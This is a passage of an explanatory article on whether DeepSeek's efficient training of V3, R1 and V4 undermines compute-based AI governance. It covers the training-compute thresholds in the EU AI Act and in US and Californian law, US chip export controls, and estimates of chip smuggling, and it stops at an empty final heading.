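# Does DeepSeek's efficiency undermine compute-based AI governance? The debate among AI safety writers

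## What did DeepSeek do, and why did it matter for compute governance?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company led by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model built on the same base that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. R1 scored close to o1, the reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek reported using strikingly little computing power to develop it. On 27 January, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value.

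The news also unsettled people who work on compute governance, which tries to steer AI development by measuring, limiting or monitoring the computing power (or "compute") it uses. By then the European Union had written a compute threshold into law, and the United States had built much of its technology policy towards China on denying it AI chips. If a company could come near the frontier with a fraction of the expected compute, those rules might be targeting the wrong thing. Whether that follows depends on each rule's purpose and on what DeepSeek actually spent, and the argument in January 2025 was often imprecise about both.

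### Why governments reached for compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these for a government to regulate. A large training run is detectable because it occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas data, code and trained models are easy to copy. Compute is also countable in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Finally, a handful of firms dominate the design of the chips, their fabrication and the machines that print them, so a regulator has few companies to monitor.

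This matters because training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a rough proxy for capability. As developers add compute, together with data and parameters, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Its ability at real tasks also rises, though less smoothly and with occasional jumps. Training compute also has practical advantages for lawyers, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. A developer can estimate it before training starts, others can verify it afterwards, and a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies.

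The same article warns that better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and for that reason treats a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look. Sastry and colleagues also list algorithmic progress among the limits of compute governance as a whole. Researchers in the field had therefore allowed for something like DeepSeek in principle a year before R1. They had not settled which policies a large efficiency gain would damage, or how badly.

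There are three of these policies, and they work quite differently.

A training-compute threshold is the amount of compute, measured in FLOP, above which a developer has legal duties, such as notifying a government or testing for dangerous abilities. It doesn't prohibit anyone from training a model. It fails when models that deserve scrutiny are trained with less compute than the threshold.

Export controls restrict who can buy the hardware. In October 2022 the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and tightly controlled the equipment for making them. It updated the rules in October 2023. The controls are meant to slow a rival, so they fail if the rival gets enough chips anyway (how many DeepSeek had in total was disputed) or learns to manage with few.

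A compute cap would go further and limit the operations or hardware a developer may use at all. The strictest version would ban training runs above a certain size. Caps remain proposals. Sastry and colleagues describe mechanisms including physical limits on networking between chips, so that nobody can join enough of them into one large machine, and a system that requires several parties to consent before a risky run begins. Of the three policies, a fixed cap looks the most vulnerable to efficiency gains, because anything developers learn to do under the cap is legal and triggers no further check.

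### How DeepSeek made V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing mechanism sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing only as much arithmetic as a far smaller one. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and made training more efficient still by doing much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process and take less memory.

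DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 controls, with slower links between chips. Slow links especially hurt a mixture-of-experts model, because tokens must travel between machines to reach their experts. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that overlapped most of this communication with computation, so the chips were seldom idle. The main training stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or a little under two months on the cluster. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

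R1 came from the same base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual step of showing the model worked examples by humans. It set questions in mathematics, coding and logic, took 16 answers to each, and used simple rules to check whether the final answer was right and the format correct. It then scored each answer against the others in its group:

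advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

An answer that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage, and training makes answers like it more probable. The usual method needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that network, which saves memory and compute. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English midway.

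To make R1, the repaired version, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model generate solutions and kept the correct ones. DeepSeek then trained the base model afresh on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were these solutions. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers.

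In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the AIME mathematics contest (79.8% against 79.2%) and slightly lower on competitive programming. It was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%). Calling R1 "close to the best American models" is fair for mathematics and coding contests but rather generous for general knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

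All this reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of V3's total, according to a later revision of the R1 paper. In the January 2025 debate, people could only guess at this number.

### The training compute, step by step

The legal thresholds count operations, so GPU-hours need converting. There is a standard rule of thumb. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication, one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works backwards through the network to correct the error. That gives six operations per active parameter per token:

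- 6 × 37 billion active parameters = 2.22 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- 2.22 × 10¹¹ × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic, so the total's second digit is not very reliable, but its order of magnitude looks right. Dividing the total by the 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a plausible sustained rate for data-centre hardware of that generation. Since DeepSeek supplied both figures, the agreement shows only that its account is internally consistent.

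R1 adds little to the total. If its reinforcement learning ran at the same rate per hour as V3's training, it used about 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The actual figure is probably lower, because generating answers tends to use chips less fully.

The mixture-of-experts design matters a good deal here. A conventional model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data, eighteen times as much. (That overstates the real saving, as a conventional model could probably match V3 with far fewer parameters.)

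### Where that falls against the law

DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the main threshold in the EU's AI Act and about a thirtieth of the threshold set in both a US executive order and a Californian statute.

In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, under Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but may contest the classification. Article 55, as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce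 them with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover and, as the most severe measure, an order to withdraw the model.

The Act can still apply to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and Article 51 provides for changing the threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements". The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties such as complying with copyright law. V3's training compute was about thirty times that lower threshold.

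President Biden signed the American order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

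California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later in the count (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. V3 and R1 fall below the threshold, a gap the legislature acknowledged. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind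 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

By DeepSeek's figures, a model near the frontier in reasoning fell below all of these main thresholds, and far below the American ones. Much of the later argument rests on this. Whether it was a surprise, given how fast training was already getting cheaper, is a separate question.

### What the $5.5 million bought

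Most of the public heard about DeepSeek-V3's reported cost but not the FLOP used to train it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the computing time for V3's final run. The report excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

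People began repeating the $5.5 million figure as the price of creating R1. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose surveys of AI news are widely read among AI safety writers, objected at the time. He thought the number was real and DeepSeek's engineering superb, but said people were equating the direct compute cost of training V3 with the full cost of producing R1. He pointed out that DeepSeek had built its own cluster rather than renting chips by the hour, and had tuned the hardware and software to each other, which cost much more than $5.5 million. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 then, the 2,048 chips alone would cost about $51 million. The $5.5 million also excludes the cost of staff, assembling the data and getting from V3 to R1.

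DeepSeek later valued that last step at only $294,000, using the same rate of $2 an hour, so Mowshowitz's point holds for R1 mainly because of the cluster, the people and the failed experiments. DeepSeek also tuned the released version of V3 partly on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and neither sum includes the work of making that earlier model.

The correction means a newcomer could not have made R1 with just $5.5 million, since they would first have needed the cluster and the expertise. But the legal thresholds used in compute governance are based on the number of operations, and the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure is the same regardless of what the chips and salaries cost.

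Two disputes followed. The first was about whether compute was still a useful means of governing AI. The journalist Karen Hao took DeepSeek as proof that relentless scaling was neither the only way to develop AI nor the best. Mowshowitz replied to arguments of this kind that the same methods would have produced an even better model with more compute, so compute thresholds were still useful. The second dispute was about racing and proliferation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 by promising to bring forward some releases, which Mowshowitz read as a decision to go faster with fewer precautions. By then, R1's weights were on computers all over the world.

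## Do cheaper training runs make training-compute thresholds useless?

Whether V3 should have surprised anyone depends on how fast the compute needed for training was already falling. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim say that algorithmic progress has, over the long run, halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, twelve years brings eighteen halvings, a 262,000-fold reduction. One year brings a 2.8-fold reduction, rounded to three in the arithmetic below.

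Nobody knows this rate precisely. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite two studies of image classifiers. The one ending in 2019 implies a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and the one continuing to 2022 implies 2.5-fold. They found little analysis of the rate for language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, recalls a figure of 1.68 from work his team published in 2020 and guesses that the rate is now about four, but his guess includes cheaper hardware. Lin and Heim put the doubling time for hardware performance per dollar at two years, and combining that with their algorithmic rate also gives four.

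Amodei used this rate to argue that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and finished training nine to twelve months earlier. In that time, the cost of training an equally good model should have fallen by a factor of three or four. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which Amodei thought accounted for another factor of two. An eightfold saving would therefore have been normal, and V3's reported $5.6 million represents a saving of about that size or slightly less. Amodei runs a competitor, gave no exact cost for Sonnet and estimated the factor of two himself, so an independent check would be useful.

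Counting operations allows a rough comparison. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 came a little over two years later and used a sixth of that. On the long-run trend, matching GPT-4's performance by then should have taken about a tenth of the original compute. V3 used more than that but was also the better model, so it looks close to the trend on this measure too, though it is hard to say how much extra compute its lead over GPT-4 would have required.

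Some people doubted that frontier companies were following the trend. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, guessed that the whole gain since GPT-4 was only about threefold. Many newer models looked efficient because developers had trained small models on far more data than their size warranted, which makes a model cheap to run but wastes training compute. Better data and fine-tuning had also helped, but the commenter expected those gains to run out. The commenter thought V3 might be an exception. Both views could be right if V3 was on the long-run trend while the models other companies had released lagged behind it.

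If V3 was on trend, anyone drafting the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 could have predicted the gap in the law. With training efficiency tripling each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later. That matches V3's total to two digits, though so close a match is luck.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, concluded that the previous year's talk of limiting open models by a compute threshold had been "nothing but our Silicon Valley hubris". Mowshowitz still thought thresholds useful, since the larger companies would now apply DeepSeek's methods with more compute. A strategy post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, called the news a "small update" against compute governance but still rated it a very important lever. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then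 at the AI company Cohere, had made a general case against fixed thresholds in 2024, before R1. She argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too quickly, to be captured by a fixed number.

A good part of this disagreement comes from people looking at different ends of the same change, which Pilz and colleagues had described more than a year before R1. They write a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on training compute:

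p = f(i), where p is performance and i is the investment in compute

Better algorithms and cheaper chips raise f at every level of spending. At a fixed level of performance, the spending needed falls, and so more developers can afford it. They call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At a fixed budget, performance rises, and it rises for the richest developer as well as for everyone else. They call this the performance effect. One shift in the curve produces both, except where performance is already near a ceiling. (Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra efficiency does little for whoever is ahead.)

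Fan's post describes both effects, since he also wrote that a tenfold saving would bring AI ten times more powerful on the compute companies already had. That overstates the gain, because returns to compute diminish. In an illustration of Amodei's, each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points. But Fan is right that savings lead to more powerful AI on the same compute, and this is the reason Mowshowitz gave for keeping thresholds.

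Whether efficiency gains undermine a compute threshold depends on what a regulator uses it for. One use is to identify the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest compute investors, because those investors reach each new level of performance first. Overseeing them therefore covers the most severe risks, at least for a time. Efficiency gains don't make thresholds less useful for this, provided the leaders can adopt the gains too and keep spending more than anyone else. V3 is weak evidence against this use, because DeepSeek was following others to a level they had already reached, which takes less compute than getting there first.

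The other use of a threshold is to mark a level of danger. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, that ability doesn't become safer when better models appear elsewhere. The access effect then weakens the threshold, because developers can reach the dangerous level with fewer operations each year. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about two years without buying more chips. Pilz and colleagues treat this interval as time for governments to prepare, but their model can't be used to estimate its length because it assumes only that the curve rises, not how steeply. There is no interval if the leader publishes its weights.

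### What happens to a fixed number

Suppose that only the largest training run in the world, at 10²⁵ FLOP, can reach a certain capability today. Suppose also that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the largest run grows fourfold a year, the historical rate that Pilz and colleagues cite (a doubling about every six months).

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | FLOP in the largest run |
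|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 40 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 160 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | 640 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, training a model with the capability that the lawmakers had in mind takes only a ninth of the threshold compute, so such models can fall below the threshold. In the same two years, the largest training run has grown to sixteen times the threshold, and many unremarkable models have probably crossed it too. After a little over four years, the capability would take less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's lower threshold for general-purpose models.

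Cheaper hardware lets more companies afford training runs of 10²⁵ operations, so more models cross the threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations and more capable models stay below the line. Estimates of how fast the dollar cost of AI is falling, like Amodei's fourfold figure, combine the two effects, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether the threshold will more often cover models it shouldn't or miss models it should cover.

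By the spring of 2025 the European Commission was seeing both problems. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The two problems aren't equally serious, because a company can contest the classification of a harmless model above the threshold, but somebody in the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below it.

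The count also leaves out some sources of a model's capability. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 do better when they use more compute to reason after training, as Lin and Heim point out, but a training total doesn't include this inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) lists added inference compute among four ways around a training threshold that other researchers had identified. The other three are fine-tuning an existing model, transferring ability from a larger model by methods such as distillation, and enlarging a model after its initial training.

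### DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek's later models give a more recent test. The company released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. That is 2.4 times V3's total size but only a third more active parameters. With the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

- 6 × 49 billion = 2.94 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
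- 10²⁵ ÷ 2.94 × 10¹¹ ≈ 34 trillion tokens

V4-Pro therefore crosses the EU's main threshold only if DeepSeek trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, 2.3 times as many as V3. Training it on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. It would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach even the EU threshold. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and the extra computation for long texts, so the true token counts needed are somewhat lower.

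V4-Pro was close to the best closed models of that spring but did not lead them. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, it scored 67.9, against 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 68.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So sixteen months after V3, DeepSeek could still build a near-frontier model with a training run of around 10²⁵ FLOP. A few trillion tokens of training data can move such a model from just below the threshold to just above it, and it is hard to believe that this much extra data determines whether the model poses a systemic risk.

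This is poor evidence against a threshold meant only to identify the leading models, since V4-Pro wasn't one of them, but much better evidence against treating 10²⁵ FLOP as a measure of what a model can do.

### Three possible repairs

The obvious fix is to change the threshold. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to do this when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. But the article contains no formula, and the two trends call for opposite changes. In the example above, the Commission would have to raise the threshold sixteenfold in two years to keep pace with the largest runs, but lower it ninefold to keep pace with the fixed capability.

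Most proposals would raise the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That would exempt many companies with ordinary models, and it makes sense if the purpose is to identify the leaders. But at fourfold yearly growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about twenty months, so the periodic review matters more than the new number.

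*Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post about an earlier Californian bill, explains the danger of raising a compute threshold automatically. Suppose that models become unsafe at some unknown level, say 10³⁰ FLOP. A threshold that rises with the industry's budgets will eventually pass that level and exempt unsafe models. The post instead recommends a fixed number that legislators raise once they have learned that models of a given size are safe, much as California has raised its minimum wage. This approach is cautious, but it only guards against growing budgets. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover a developer who can build an equally capable model with 10²⁵.

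An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models trained with less compute that matched the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The second clause sets a capability threshold and uses compute only to define it. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could reach that threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026, and the clause would still apply.

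Critics objected that the clause was vague because it didn't say what a model had to be equally good at, or on which benchmarks. The bill left this to guidance from a state department. The post defends that choice on the ground that any single named benchmark is too easy to game, which seems fair. But when the bill appeared, its 10²⁶ threshold was a little above the compute used to train any existing model, so officials would have had to compare real models with one that nobody had yet built. It isn't clear whether R1 would have qualified. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, defines a frontier model only by the number of operations used to train it.

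The EU applies the same idea through designation, which the Commission can use on a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Out-Law says the criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the number of registered users and the compute used. It thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream model like DeepSeek's, whatever its FLOP count.

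Of the three repairs, this one deals most directly with the access effect, because officials can examine the model itself. But it takes effect later than a compute threshold, which lets a developer know before a run begins that duties are coming. Officials can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and with an open-weight model that may be after thousands of people have downloaded it. Designation also takes staff and judgment for each model, whereas a compute presumption applies automatically. Designation therefore makes more sense as an addition to a threshold than as a replacement. Regnier described the Commission's thinking in the same way, saying the threshold would be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

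### The EU's review of its threshold

The Commission has been slow to act on that thinking. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice on AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, without reopening the law.

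CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected to relying on any one-dimensional threshold, whereas some other critics wanted a different number. The Act was originally designed around the uses of AI systems, and legislators added the compute thresholds for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. In CERRE's view, this moved the law away from technological neutrality.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 put the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is odd if DeepSeek was the worry, because a better threshold mostly helps with models above it, and officials need the criteria for capable models below it.

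By April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, and enforcement began in August.

In November a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers raised a more basic problem in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. This matters for a model like V4-Pro wherever the line is. Anyone can count the parameters in its published weights. But as Amodei noted of V3, outsiders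 cannot verify how many tokens a developer used, and for V4-Pro the legal presumption depends on that number.

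## Does control over chips still restrain AI development?

Export controls act on the chips themselves, so they don't depend on what developers declare or where a legislature sets a threshold. But in January 2025, critics of the controls complained that the chip shortage had made China's engineers better.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argues that American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers couldn't get ahead by adding more hardware, so they had to find more efficient ways to train models. The controls may therefore have sped up the progress that Washington wanted to slow. Once China makes its own leading chips, which the commentary considers inevitable, it will have the efficient methods as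 well.

Some of V3's engineering fits this account, such as the software that made up for the H800's slow links. Other parts, such as multi-head latent attention, fit less well. DeepSeek invented this technique, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a text to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng said that a young researcher thought of it after studying how attention mechanisms had evolved, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. Scarcity may have motivated that work, but so may ordinary curiosity.

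Even if chip scarcity explains all of DeepSeek's efficiency, labs outside China could benefit too, because DeepSeek had published its methods. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, expected V3's main architectural innovations to improve much larger models as well. The controls are counterproductive only if Chinese labs would be further behind with all the chips they wanted. Liang didn't seem to believe that, since he said in the same interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been.

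The interview is also the source of a number that people often quote as DeepSeek's shortage of chips. Liang estimated that China's best labs needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model structure and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data:

2 × 2 = 4 times the computing power for the same result

This is a handicap in efficiency, not a measure of how many chips anyone had. It is hard to reconcile with the Brookings argument, because nearly two years after the first controls, Liang still thought Chinese labs were less efficient than their foreign rivals. V3 came out five months later and may have closed much of that gap.

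### The case for waiting

Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang replied to the critics in the newsletter ChinaTalk within days of R1's release. They thought it was too early to call the controls a failure, since the real restrictions on chips had begun only in October 2023. The H800, which the 2022 rules still allowed, performed much like an H100 for DeepSeek's kind of work. V3 is therefore little evidence of how a Chinese company fares when it can't buy good chips. Chinese companies were also still using data centres they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the ban, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the shortage to hurt Chinese companies when they had to add to those chips or replace them.

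They also doubted that DeepSeek had been short of chips while it learned to be efficient. The company had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and reportedly 50,000 H800s. V3's final training run used 2,048 of the H800s. They thought DeepSeek probably needed much of the rest for trial and error, and that a company may therefore need many chips to learn how to train models efficiently.

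The 50,000 figure is often repeated but uncertain. It comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk called it the "best guess" of the firm's founder, Dylan Patel. Amodei gives the same total but describes it as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, the last of which were weaker for training and still legal to sell to China. Minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the minutes put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 chips of the H100's family, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and they may leave out rented chips or those of Liang's hedge fund. If they are accurate and complete, DeepSeek did its 2025 work with far fewer than 50,000 chips. The figure of 10,000 A100s is more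 certain because DeepSeek acknowledged those chips publicly.

Heim and Huang's most useful point is that export controls limit what a company can do beyond a single training run. AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to run models. A single training run is hard for the controls to stop, because a company can reserve its best chips for two months to finish it. But the company can't also serve millions of users, generate training data with its existing models and try out new ideas at the same time. Heim and Huang accept that capabilities will spread anyway as training gets cheaper, and they defend the controls as a way to gain time.

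Amodei went further and argued that R1 made the controls more important. In his view, companies spend whatever they save through efficiency on training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have those chips. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead, perhaps for a long time, because AI can help build better AI. If China could, Amodei feared that it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. On this view, efficiency raises the value of each chip, including those a rival can't buy. The argument depends heavily on the forecasts that the decisive models would need millions of chips and that governments could keep that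 many out of China.

### V4's shortage of chips

DeepSeek's release of V4 in April 2026 bore out Heim and Huang's prediction about deployment. The company announced that it could offer only limited access to V4-Pro because it lacked high-end computing power. It expected to cut the price once Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later that year. Until then, Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A company has little reason to invent a shortage of its own product, so the shortage is established. In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still described DeepSeek as unable to buy the compute it needed.

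The controls probably weren't the only cause. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays reports from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek was short of cash as well as chips. They also describe a serious training failure in mid-2025, while the company was adapting to different chips, and attribute V4's delay partly to the move from Nvidia to Huawei. In the leaked minutes, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power. But he also says that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on compute. So DeepSeek is short of money too, although Liang said in 2024 that money was never the problem.

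Nobody has established which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. The company named the H800 in its V3 report but didn't say what hardware it used for V4. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, US officials have asserted that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Huawei said that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. Liang came closest to an admission in the leaked minutes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports him as saying that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", but he didn't say that V4 ran on them.

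### Smuggling on a large scale

In January 2025 Amodei wasn't worried that some chips might be smuggled. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that hiding ten billion is hard, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to between 750,000 and a million chips.

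The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues comes from customs data. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a server travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China, China counts it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as going to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the units coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers cost that much. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The evidence is circumstantial, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells, but the customs discrepancy is large and anyone can look it up. If the estimate is right, Amodei was correct that smuggling on this scale is hard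 to hide, but too optimistic that someone would stop it.

The US government tightened the rules in November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on selling AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and a licence requirement for five more countries. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the administration was divided over how far to restrict such sales. It has also been legal for Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

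China could also get around the controls by using its own chips, which may yet prove the Brookings argument right in a different form. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) reports for a Chinese state newspaper that on 1 December DeepSeek released its software for running models on Ascend chips and said its own operations had proved the chips for this purpose. Training models on them is harder. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend chips in 2027, but according to an October analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, domestic chips had not yet been proven capable of supporting frontier training. The difficulty is keeping ten thousand or more chips communicating and recovering from faults, and the analysis gives 2028 as the earliest date for a full verdict.

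### What a follower borrows

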